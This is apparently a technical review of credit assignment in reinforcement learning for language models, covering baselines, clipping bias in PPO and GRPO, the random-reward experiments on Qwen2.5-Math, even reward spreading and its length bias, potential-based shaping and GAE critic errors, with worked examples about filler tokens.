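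The boundary between safe and unsafe is a rate of 1/t. The chance of drawing arm a forever is the product of π_t(a) over all steps t. If the chance of drawing another arm shrinks faster than 1/t, for example as 1/t^1.1, the product is positive and the learner may never try another arm. If that chance shrinks no faster than 1/t, the product is zero and the learner is certain to draw another arm eventually.

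Without a baseline, the natural gradient has an infinite committal rate when all rewards are positive, because the chance of drawing a different arm shrinks exponentially. Using the expected reward as the baseline lowers the rate to 1. As one arm's probability approaches 1, the expected reward approaches that arm's reward, so the arm's advantage approaches zero and the updates slow down. Mei and colleagues prove that this baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1, and they extend the result to problems with many situations and choices.

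Variance can't explain the improvement, because the variance of the natural-gradient update is unbounded with or without the baseline. The committal rate is therefore a reason to prefer the expected reward as a baseline even where it isn't the minimum-variance one. But we can infer little from it about how fast the learner improves. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had an average reward of about 0.97 and the runner-up about 0.95. The learner started with an 88% probability of choosing the runner-up and needed about eight million updates to move away from it.

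For an ordinary gradient with two arms and no baseline, each draw of arm a raises its logit by the learning rate times the reward times 1 − π(a). The step shrinks as π(a) approaches 1, and 1 − π(a) falls like 1/t, so the committal rate is 1. This is consistent with the proof for two arms by Chung and colleagues. Language models usually get far fewer than a million updates, so the practical risk for them is probably a long delay rather than permanent lock-in.

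### A filler phrase that gets lucky

The worked example shows how this could affect filler. Baselines of 0 and 1 are equally far from the expected reward of 1/2, and with either one, the pushes on θ, the logit for filler, have an average of zero and a variance of 1/8. With a baseline of 0, only right answers move θ, making whatever they contain more likely, while with a baseline of 1, only wrong answers move it, making whatever they contain less likely.

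With the baseline of 0, one answer per update, and an unrealistically large learning rate of 1, a first right answer that happens to contain filler raises the probability of filler from 50% to 62%. If the next three right answers also contain filler, the probability rises to 71%, 76% and then 80%. The chance that the first four right answers all contain filler is about 17%, compared with 6% without learning between answers. The opposite streak is equally likely, so there is no bias toward filler, but whichever choice happens to appear in the early right answers becomes more likely in later ones.

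With a baseline of 1/2, wrong answers also change the model. Once filler is common, it appears in most wrong answers too, and these lower its probability as often as right answers raise it. A lucky streak therefore tends to end sooner. However, nothing brings the probability of filler back to 50%. If the model learns to get every answer right, the expected reward becomes 1, the advantages become zero, and filler stays at whatever probability it has drifted to. Without a baseline, the probability of filler would keep changing even at perfect accuracy. The changes would shrink as it approached 0% or 100%, so the model would spend most of its time near one of the extremes.

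Sampling a group of answers doesn't remove luck either. Suppose one of four answers is right, and that answer and one wrong answer contain filler. The leave-one-out advantages are 1 for the right answer and −1/3 for each wrong one, so the average push on θ is +1/6, two thirds of the true signal on token 1. If the two answers with filler had both been wrong, the push would have been −1/6. Such coincidences have less effect in larger groups, but a trainer can't tell from this group alone whether a phrase was useful or appeared in the right answer by chance.

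*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that a language model can pick the correct option on a multiple-choice question despite flawed reasoning, and that training then reinforces that reasoning. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer.) Unlike harmless filler, flawed reasoning usually lowers the expected reward, so with a baseline the average update makes it less likely. But if the wrong options are easy to eliminate, flawed reasoning succeeds almost as often as sound reasoning, and this effect becomes weak.

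The experiments on committal behavior used only bandits and gridworlds. The extension to filler in a language model is an inference.

### How clipping can turn random rewards into a push

Clipping is different because it can change the average update. In PPO and GRPO, it removes a token's contribution to the policy gradient once ρ, the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, rises above 1 + ε for a positive advantage or falls below 1 − ε for a negative one. The value of ε is usually 0.2.

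Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, work out what this does when the rewards are coin tosses. Without clipping, positive and negative advantages cancel, and the average push on every token is zero. With clipping, the average push is

- +μ · ∇ρ if ρ < 1 − ε
- 0 if ρ is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε
- −μ · ∇ρ if ρ > 1 + ε

where μ is a positive number, the average size of the positive advantages times how often they occur. Once a token's probability has risen too far, clipping blocks the pushes that would raise it further but keeps the ones that lower it. The result is a pull back toward the old probability.

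Shao and colleagues argue that this effect favors tokens that are already likely. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token that started at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never limits that token's increase. For a token that started at 0.02, clipping starts to limit the increase at 0.024.

The argument is incomplete because the alternatives to a common token also have limits. If filler has a probability of 85% and stopping has 15%, the limits for stopping are 12% and 18%. The logit can drift 0.26 toward filler before the pull starts, but only 0.22 toward stopping. The bias does favor the more common choice, but it is the small difference between two opposing pulls. When the two choices are equally likely, the limits are symmetrical and there is no bias.

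### The random-reward experiments

The calculation was meant to explain a surprising result with real language models. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with seven billion weights, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. Between runs, they changed only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

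| Rule for a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Answer contains a box for the final result | 13.8 |

Random rewards led to large gains whether their probability was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001, though at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected, since every advantage is then zero.

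Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, which it wrote as part of its reasoning but could not run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain in accuracy. Shao and colleagues also got the untrained model to use code by making it begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, and its accuracy rose to 64.4%. Code reasoning therefore probably caused some of the improvement.

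To test the role of clipping, Shao and colleagues either switched it off in the program or arranged the batches so that each set of answers was used for only one update, which keeps the ratio at 1, so clipping never applies. The average probability of the model's tokens rose and code became more frequent with clipping, but neither happened consistently without it. The runs with clipping switched off in the program varied greatly between random seeds, and some still reached high accuracy. They suggest that groups of 16 give noisy updates that may accidentally reinforce a useful way of reasoning. The runs with rearranged batches were stable but had only an eighth as many updates, so they don't isolate the effect of clipping.

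The first version of the paper did not establish the exact mechanism. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues give clipping bias as the explanation.

### Did the model remember the problems?

Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Even for Qwen, the gains from uninformative rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition, whose problems appeared after the model's release. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems during its original training. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen completed none of the problems from a benchmark that came out after its release.

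Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps each. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced unstable training and little or no gain. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach new arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory explains the whole effect on MATH-500, since a long calculation also gives the model less opportunity to benefit from habits such as writing code.

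The starting score of 49.4% was also misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a question, and that training largely brought it up to that level. Shao and colleagues had similarly found that adding meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt raised accuracy to 68.8% without any training, nearly the accuracy reached after 300 steps of training with random rewards.

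Memorization and clipping bias are compatible explanations, because memorization concerns what the model already strongly tended to produce and clipping bias concerns why training strengthened that tendency. Wu and colleagues themselves rely on clipping bias, arguing that it favors memorized tokens with a probability of 0.85 but has almost no effect on tokens at 0.5, because those stay between their limits of 0.4 and 0.6. But by the same formula, clipping bias doesn't directly push a token at 0.85 either unless its probability falls below 0.68, so the contrast is less clear than they suggest.

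*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of Qwen that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats as leaked the problems the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what it needs to show.

### Is clipping responsible?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping bias does not cause the gains from training with random rewards. In their runs, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

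That last comparison is unconvincing because, with random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, so its size measures noise. A consistent bias one seventeenth the size of the noise from one answer would equal the remaining noise after averaging about 300 answers, and training uses many thousands. The calculation neither shows that such a bias exists nor rules one out. The runs without clipping are better evidence. They conflict with the average result of Shao and colleagues, but not with the occasional successes in Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs.

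Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model relative to the difficulty of the problems. A version of Llama that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before its gradients exploded. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed no consistent improvement when they trained it on harder competition problems. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having seen MATH-500, according to Chen and colleagues.

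Their theory shows that random rewards disturb training less when most answers in a group are right. But the average advantage of a right answer is still zero, so the theory can explain why strong models are more stable but not why they improve.

Code reasoning also can't fully explain why uninformative rewards can help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though the model almost never used code before or after training. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the question as open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

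For filler, the effect on a model's habits matters more than the effect on accuracy, and the two sides' findings are closer on habits. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards made the model concentrate its probability on fewer answers with clipping, but made its answers more varied without it. Shao and colleagues found that clipping strengthened what the model already tended to do. Clipping could also reinforce a filler phrase that a model already uses often, even if the reward had nothing to do with the phrase, but these experiments tracked code and accuracy, not filler.

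## Spreading one reward evenly over all tokens

Clipping changes the average push on a token by removing some of the pushes. A trainer can also change the average by changing when the reward arrives. Even spreading gives a reward of R/T at each of the T tokens instead of the whole reward R at the last token, so a reward of 1 for a four-token answer becomes four rewards of 1/4.

Spreading the reward evenly is meant to help PPO's critic, but it adds no information about which tokens mattered. If the only reward comes after hundreds of tokens, the critic's predictions for early tokens improve slowly. Rewards along the way give it something to learn from sooner.

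The rewards still add up to R, but this does not guarantee that the average update stays the same. Several papers nonetheless treat the equal total as proof that spreading is safe.

### What equal totals guarantee

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduces a method for tasks with delayed rewards, gives the standard argument. It calls two versions of a task return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the totals also match in every episode. Even spreading meets the strict condition, so it doesn't change any policy's expected total reward or which policies have the highest.

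That result concerns which policies are best, not whether a particular update moves the model toward them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also conclude that even a poor redistribution ensures correct learning. This doesn't follow if the trainer credits each token with its return-to-go, because spreading the reward evenly breaks the rule that earlier rewards must not depend on later choices. The reward at token 1 is R/T, and the response length T depends on every later decision to stop or continue.

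The exact requirement is slightly weaker. Dropping C_t, the sum of the rewards before token t, leaves the average push on token t unchanged if, given the text so far, the expected value of C_t does not depend on which token is chosen at position t. Spreading the reward evenly usually does not meet this requirement.

### Why stopping and continuing get different credit

At token t, T − t + 1 shares are still to come, including the token's own. The return-to-go is therefore

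G_t = R · (T − t + 1) / T

The first token gets credit for all of R and the last for only R/T. If every answer had the same length, this would only slow learning at later positions, because the average update for each token would be the correct one multiplied by a fixed fraction. But the length T depends on which tokens the model writes, so the fraction is not fixed.

Suppose a model has written 99 tokens and can either end the answer with the 100th or continue for another 100, with the same reward R either way. The token that ends the answer gets R/100. The token that continues it gets 101R/200, about 50 times as much, because it is credited with its own share and the shares of the 100 tokens after it. If R is 1 and the two choices are equally likely, the average push toward continuing is about 0.12, half the push a token would get if it determined whether the answer was right. The imbalance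 grows with length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts the average answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on AIME competition problems at about 23,000 tokens. Even spreading would give the last token of such an answer about 1/23,000 of the reward.

The bias has a simple general form. Return-to-go leaves out t − 1 shares of R/T, so the average push on token t differs from the correct one by

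−(t − 1) · E[ (R/T) · s_t ]

The expectation is the direction that raises reward per token, so the update contains a push to lower reward per token, which gets stronger later in the answer. If rewards are positive, writing more can lower reward per token. If they are negative, the push favors stopping early, because dividing the same penalty among fewer tokens makes each token's reward more negative. The size of a token's share doesn't indicate whether that token was good.

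Whether training favors long or short answers can therefore depend on the reward's zero point. This zero point is often arbitrary, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, which determine only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. If the whole reward comes at the last token, the added 10 makes the gradient estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If the reward is spread evenly and each token is credited with its return-to-go, the change adds 10 · (T − t + 1)/T to the credit of token t in an answer of T tokens, which favors longer answers.

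The bias disappears if every token gets credit for the full sum, including the shares before it. But the full sum is R, so the update is then identical to the one from a single final reward, and the spreading has no effect. This is the case for GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE in their usual form, since they give every token in an answer the same advantage. Spreading makes a difference in PPO, which computes a separate return for each token. (PPO usually blends the observed return with the critic's predictions, using a setting called λ. The formulas here are for λ = 1, where it uses the observed return alone.)

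Even spreading also differs from dividing an answer's loss by its length, which multiplies every token's score by the same fraction of the advantage, regardless of the token's position. *ARCA* (2026) calls this second method "uniform token credit" and notes that it is a length-normalized version of the usual update.

### What happens to filler in the worked example

In the worked example, the average push on θ, the logit for filler, is zero under an unbiased update. With even spreading, token 2 gets half of the reward if it ends the response at length 2, and nine tenths if it begins filler that brings the length to 10. The table gives the push on θ for three ways of scoring wrong and right answers.

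| Answer | Credit at token 2 | Wrong 0, right 1 | Wrong −1, right 0 | Wrong −1/2, right +1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right, stop | R/2 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| right, filler | 9R/10 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.225 |
| wrong, stop | R/2 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| wrong, filler | 9R/10 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.225 |
| **Mean** | | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| **Mean after a right first token** | | +0.10 | 0 | +0.05 |
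| **Mean after a wrong first token** | | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

All three scales reward being right equally. The first teaches the model to add filler, and the second teaches it to stop. The third has no overall effect on a single shared logit, but a real model can behave differently after different openings. With that scale, it would learn to write more after a good start and less after a bad one, although neither habit affects the reward.

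Subtracting a baseline from the return-to-go doesn't help if the trainer fixes the baseline before token 2, because such a baseline doesn't change the average update. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1 and a perfect critic predicts the return-to-go at token 2. After a right first token, it predicts 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. Stopping then has an advantage of −0.2 and filler has +0.2, and both push θ up by 0.1. The critic has removed the noise in right answers, so every right answer now pushes toward filler. Subtracting 1/2 from the reward before spreading it is a different operation, and it gives the last column of the table.

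In this example, return equivalence holds trivially because filler doesn't lower the reward, so a model that always adds it is still optimal. If filler does lower the reward, the update can move away from the best policy. Suppose a right answer with filler earns 0.9 instead of 1. Stopping is then strictly better, but it gets credit of 0.5, while filler gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Filler would have to cut the reward by more than 44% before the average update made it less likely.

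Spreading the reward evenly reduces noise. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of the push on θ falls from 0.125 to about 0.064. Despite the bias, the expected squared error is lower than with a final reward and no baseline if each update averages up to 24 answers, but higher with 25 or more. An ordinary baseline of 1/2 reduces the variance to 0.0625 without adding bias, so in this case there is no reason to accept the bias from even spreading.

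### Potential-based reward shaping

There is a way to add rewards at every token without this problem. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ of the text so far, called the potential, and adds to each token's reward the amount by which the token changes it:

F_t = Φ(h_(t+1)) − Φ(h_t)

(In tasks that discount later rewards, the discount factor multiplies the first term. Language model training usually sets it to 1.) Over a whole answer, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the potential of the finished answer minus the potential of the prompt. The prompt's potential is the same for every answer to it, and every finished answer must also have the same potential, usually zero. The total reward then changes only by a constant for each prompt, so the best policies stay the same.

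Φ must depend only on the text so far, and it must have the same value for all finished answers. Suppose Φ is 0.1 times the number of tokens written so far. Each token then gets a bonus of 0.1, and the final step subtracts all the bonuses. If the designer forgets to reset Φ at the end, longer answers get more reward.

Under return-to-go, potential-based shaping turns out to be a familiar method. The shaping rewards from token t onward add up to −Φ(h_t), so the token's credit is

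R − Φ(h_t)

This is the reward minus a baseline that depends only on the text so far, so the average update is unchanged whether or not Φ predicts the reward well.

The redistribution that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call optimal also amounts to subtracting a baseline when the task is writing text. It gives each token the change in the expected final reward. In the worked example, a right first token gets 1, while a wrong first token, stopping and filler all get 0. The return-to-go at any later token is R minus the expected reward given the text so far, which is the baseline a perfect critic would provide. To approximate this redistribution, RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict the return at every step and uses the differences between successive predictions as rewards. On Atari games it improved PPO's scores, most clearly in games with delayed rewards.

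RUDDER also considers assigning credit using information from later in the sequence. It prefers differences between predictions, saying that the alternatives are prone to high variance. The alternatives can also cause bias when a trainer uses return-to-go.

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models without training another network. It runs the reward model on the answer after each token and rewards each token with the resulting change in score. In the paper's example, the question is whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the opening word "Yes" receives the largest reward. The rewards add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone. Under return-to-go, a token's credit is the final score minus the score of the partial answer before that token, so the reward model serves as the critic.

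Unlike even spreading, RED uses the reward model's scores for unfinished text to estimate which tokens mattered. Reward models learn mainly from finished answers, so these scores may be unreliable, but their errors add noise to the update, not bias. Li and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion weights to answer questions. RED outperformed a reward given only at the end with all three, and it helped PPO more than it helped leave-one-out REINFORCE.

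### Is attention-based credit potential-based?

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward among tokens according to the reward model's attention. A transformer reward model gives each token a weight when it combines their information to produce a score. Attention-based credit averages the last layer's weights over its attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. A token with weight α_t receives α_t · R. A parameter β can split the reward between this scheme and the usual reward at the end of the answer.

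Chan and colleagues present a proof that the method is potential-based and therefore preserves optimal policies. Their potential after t tokens is

Φ = R · (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t)

This isn't a function of the text so far, because both R and the weights come from the finished answer. Even spreading is the case where every weight is 1/T. In the worked example, the same partial answer, a right first token, would then have a potential of 1/2 if the model stops there and 1/10 if it goes on to write filler.

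Their notation partly hides the problem. It defines R at each step as the reward for the completion that the model would write from the current text. If the model always picks its most likely token, there is only one such completion. But the potential must work for every possible next token, and a less likely token generally leads to a completion with a different reward and different weights, so the change in potential is no longer α_t · R. They suggest taking averages when the model samples its tokens, as in training, but the change in an average is not the reward that the method actually gives.

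The proposition's conclusion is still true, because the shares add up to R and return equivalence is enough to preserve the optimal policies. It holds even when β is 1 and attention alone determines the rewards, although the paper's appendix says the proposition fails in that case. But it doesn't follow that the average update is unbiased.

The size of the bias depends on where the reward model's attention falls. Suppose β is 1, the rewards are 0 and 1, and token 1 gets 90% of the attention if the answer stops but 70% if filler follows. After a right first token, stopping gets credit of 0.1 and filler gets 0.3, so the average push toward filler over all answers is +0.025, half the push from even spreading. If filler drew no attention away from token 1, the bias would be zero. It would be small if nearly all the attention always fell on the last token, since the method would then resemble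 a final reward. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case, in which attention-based credit gives much of the reward to the closing full stop.

SCAR itself divides the reward by Shapley values, a method from game theory. A phrase's share is the amount it raises the reward model's score when added to the answer, averaged over every order in which the phrases could be added. Cao and colleagues say that this is potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the optimal policy. Their proof defines what a potential is but never constructs one, and instead shows that the shares add up to R. A phrase's Shapley value depends on the phrases after it, so return-to-go can be biased here too.

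The argument from equal totals is still in use. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward within each segment of an answer using learned weights, and concludes that the result is valid for policy-gradient training because the shares add up to the segment's reward. But it divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the segment, including those of later tokens. *RREDCoT* (2026), a method for reasoning models, calls return equivalence an important condition and criticizes several variants of GRPO for breaking it and so changing the optimal policy. That criticism can be correct even though meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an unbiased update.

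### Experiments with simulated robots

The best results for even spreading come from robot control. To test the effect of delayed rewards, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, withheld rewards on two simulated walking tasks and delivered the accumulated total every k steps. A standard algorithm with a critic performed worse as k increased.

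Gangwani and colleagues give each action a reward equal to the average return of the past episodes that included it. They call this a "non-committal" way to assign credit when nothing is known about which actions mattered. They tested it with five random seeds on several walking and balancing tasks that gave the whole reward at the end. It learned faster than every alternative on all of these tasks, while the same algorithm with the original delayed reward learned nothing useful. It also helped in a task where several simulated rovers had to reach the same place together. They left for future work the question of whether the method always converges.

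Unlike even spreading, the method gives every step in the robot tasks the episode's whole return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, without dividing it by the number of steps. Longer episodes therefore receive more total reward. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an episode of 1,000 steps receives about 58% more than one of 100 steps with the same rescaled return. In some of these tasks an episode ends early if the robot falls, so an incentive to keep going may have contributed to the benefit. The same incentive would reward a language model for writing more.

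Averaging returns over past episodes would also do little for a language model, because a long partial answer is rarely repeated exactly and there would usually be only one return to average. Robots, by contrast, often revisit similar positions, and a critic can generalize between them.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, explain what even spreading assumes. They train a network to assign a reward r̂ to every step so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. To save computation, they look at only K randomly chosen steps, add up their predicted rewards, and multiply by T/K to estimate the total. They prove that this adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average over episodes of

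T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K−1)/(T−1))

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode. With K = T the penalty disappears. With K = 1 the network must predict the whole return from any single step, the penalty is at its strongest, and the best solution is even spreading averaged over episodes.

The penalty is severe when a single step determines the return. In an episode of 1,000 steps, assigning the whole return R to that step predicts the total perfectly but incurs a penalty of 999R² at K = 1 and still about 15R² at K = 64. A strong preference for smooth rewards therefore naturally leads to even spreading. Smooth rewards within an episode are different from a low-variance policy gradient, although one may contribute to the other.

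The result for K = 1 assumes that all episodes have the same length, which excludes the case that causes the length bias. Applying its formula to the worked example anyway gives a right first token 0.3, the average of 1/2 and 1/10. Stopping gets 0.5, and each of the nine remaining tokens in a filler answer gets 0.1. These rewards no longer depend on later choices, but the totals are now unequal, at 0.8 for stopping and 1.2 for filler, and the push toward filler is unchanged.

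Ren and colleagues compared their method, with K = 64, to RUDDER and to Gangwani and colleagues' method on simulated robots, using 30 runs per task. Their method generally learned faster and ended with better policies than either. It also did better in most tasks than a version without the variance penalty, so some smoothing helped. But larger values of K tended to work better, which suggests that the completely even version smooths too much.

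### Experiments with language models

Chan and colleagues compared spreading the reward evenly with giving it all at the end, on three tasks. GPT-2, a small language model, completed movie reviews and received higher rewards for positive ones. GPT-J, with six billion weights, summarized Reddit posts. The seven-billion-weight OpenLLaMA answered single questions in a dialogue. Within each task, they used PPO with the same settings for every method. Cao and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, using Chan and colleagues' code for reviews and dialogue and a model with one billion weights for summaries.

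| Task | Chan and colleagues: final reward | Chan and colleagues: even spreading | Cao and colleagues: final reward | Cao and colleagues: even spreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 6.86 | 7.73 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.93 | 6.17 |

The figures are average reward-model scores, measured during training in the first study and on test prompts after training in the second, so they are comparable only within a study. The two studies' results conflict for both reviews and dialogue. Chan and colleagues suggested that even spreading helps more when answers are long, which would explain their dialogue results. In the later study, dialogue answers could be up to 256 tokens long, yet the result was the opposite. It is therefore hard to say whether even spreading raises or lowers the reward in general.

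The methods that used more information did better within each study. Attention-based credit scored 8.32, 9.18 and 6.55 on the three tasks in the first study, and SCAR scored 9.27, 4.35 and 7.31 in the second. But attention-based credit did worse than PPO with a final reward in the question-answering experiments with RED.

There is somewhat better evidence that even spreading makes training more stable. Chan and colleagues repeated the review task with enforced lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As the reviews got longer, more of the runs with a final reward collapsed after finding a good policy, while all the methods that gave rewards along the way remained stable. The final-reward runs that succeeded performed about as well as those on shorter reviews. Chan and colleagues caution that they did little tuning, so other settings might have prevented the failures. In the later study's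 review task, scores under a final reward had a standard deviation of 0.86 across five seeds, compared with 0.02 under even spreading.

A better critic is a plausible reason. In the dialogue task, attention-based credit greatly reduced the critic's prediction error, which Chan and colleagues attribute to less noisy training targets. Smaller targets could also account for part of the reduction. Under even spreading, for instance, the return-to-go shrinks steadily toward the end of an answer, so its average square over a long answer is about a third of R². The critic's squared error would then fall by roughly two thirds even if its predictions were no more accurate relative to the targets.

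Neither study reports how long the trained models' answers became or which kinds of tokens became more common. The limits on length would have hidden part of any effect. The later study allowed only 16 to 24 tokens for reviews and generated 53 for summaries, so a model with a strong tendency to continue could add only a few words.

### A measurement of length

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, measured answer length in an experiment that spread rewards within short segments of an answer. They trained a reward model to score segments of up to about 20 tokens, then compared three ways of passing a segment's reward to its tokens: dividing it evenly, giving it to one token and zero to the others, or giving the full amount to every token. The language model was Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights and whose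 answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark averaged 1,473 characters before training.

| Treatment of a segment's reward | Length in characters | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divided evenly | 2,257 | 34.5% | 31.1% |
| Paid once | 2,666 | 34.5% | 26.0% |
| Repeated for every token | 1,795 | 23.5% | 26.3% |

Dividing the reward evenly over all tokens produced answers 15% shorter than giving it all at once, with the same unadjusted win rate. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the answers were also shorter but won less often (34.0% compared with 39.1%).

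Yin and colleagues attribute the lengths to very negative rewards for some segments in long answers. They think the zeros dilute these penalties when the trainer assigns each one to a single token, and that repeating them on every token makes them too strong. The claim about repetition is convincing, because repetition multiplies a segment's total by its number of tokens. I find dilution less convincing, because dividing a reward evenly gives the same total as assigning it once. If the single reward comes at the end of the segment, every token in the segment gets full credit for it under return-to-go, whereas with even division the later tokens get less of the penalty. The difference in length may therefore come from the critic or from PPO's other settings.

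The shorter answers are consistent with the derivation of the length bias, which predicts a push toward shorter text when the rewards are negative, but they don't confirm it. Each segment's reward was divided only within that segment, so continuing the answer could not change the shares in earlier segments. The total reward was also a sum over segments, which created a separate incentive to write more or fewer of them.

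In another comparison from the same study, Yin and colleagues used a reward model trained to score whole answers to reward every segment. The effect on length was much larger, with the average answer shrinking to 691 characters, less than half its length before training. RED also scores partial answers with an ordinary reward model, but it uses only the change from one score to the next as the reward, so the total stays tied to the score of the finished answer. When the scores themselves are the rewards, the total is no longer tied to that final score and depends directly on the number of segments.

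## Learned value estimates and the λ setting in PPO

The calculations for even spreading set λ (lambda) to 1. At that setting, PPO uses its critic only as a baseline, so the critic's errors add noise but no bias. At lower settings, PPO blends the critic's predictions into the return, and errors in those predictions can shift credit toward stopping or toward writing more, even if the whole reward comes at the end.

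### Temporal-difference errors

Let V(h_t) be the critic's prediction, before token t, of the rewards still to come. Once the answer is finished, V is zero. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, of token t is

δ_t = r_t + V(h_(t+1)) − V(h_t)

A token's TD error is its own reward plus the change in the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.6 before a token and 0.8 after it, and the token earns no reward, its TD error is 0.2.

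A single TD error depends heavily on the critic. The sum over k successive tokens depends on it less, because the predictions in between cancel:

δ_t + … + δ_(t+k−1) = r_t + … + r_(t+k−1) + V(h_(t+k)) − V(h_t)

If the sum runs to the end of the answer, only the return-to-go minus the baseline V(h_t) remains. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average these sums over all values of k, giving each extra step λ times the weight of the one before. The result is known as GAE, and it simplifies to

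A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + …

The later TD errors depend on what the model wrote after token t. With an exact critic they average to zero, so they add only noise to token t's credit, and a lower λ reduces that noise. If each TD error in a 1,000-token answer has the same variance v, the first token's credit has a variance of 1,000v at λ = 1 but only about 10v at λ = 0.95.

With an exact critic, λ = 0 would be the best choice, since it removes all of this noise without adding bias. Real critics are inexact, and Schulman and colleagues show that a λ below 1 then adds bias, while λ = 1 adds none with any critic. In their experiments, mostly with simulated robots, values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 performed poorly. The default of 0.95 for language models comes from this kind of task.

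### How critic errors favor stopping or continuing

Let e(h) be the critic's error on a text h, meaning its prediction minus the true expected reward. Compared with an exact critic, the credit for token t changes by

−e(h_t) + (1−λ) · [ e(h_(t+1)) + λ · e(h_(t+2)) + λ² · e(h_(t+3)) + … ]

*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this expansion. The term −e(h_t) depends only on the text before token t, so it acts as a harmless baseline. The rest depends on token t itself, since different tokens lead to different texts.

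Suppose the critic is off by the same amount e on every unfinished text, and d more tokens follow token t. The part in brackets then contributes e · (1 − λ^d), which is zero for a token that ends the answer because d is zero. Underestimates by the critic therefore favor stopping over continuing, and overestimates do the reverse. At λ = 0.95, the contribution reaches half of e by d = 14.

In the worked example, an answer that stops at token 2 gets the reward immediately, while an answer with filler gets it eight tokens later. With λ = 0.95 and a critic that always predicts zero, token 2 of a correct answer gets credit of 1 if it stops the answer and 0.95⁸ = 0.663 if it is filler. The table shows the push on θ, the logit for filler, for three critics at the same λ.

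| Answer | Critic stuck at 0 | Critic stuck at 1/2 | Exact critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right, stop | −0.500 | −0.250 | 0 |
| right, filler | +0.332 | +0.166 | 0 |
| wrong, stop | 0 | +0.250 | 0 |
| wrong, filler | 0 | −0.166 | 0 |
| **Mean** | −0.042 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean after a right first token** | −0.084 | −0.042 | 0 |
| **Mean after a wrong first token** | 0 | +0.042 | 0 |

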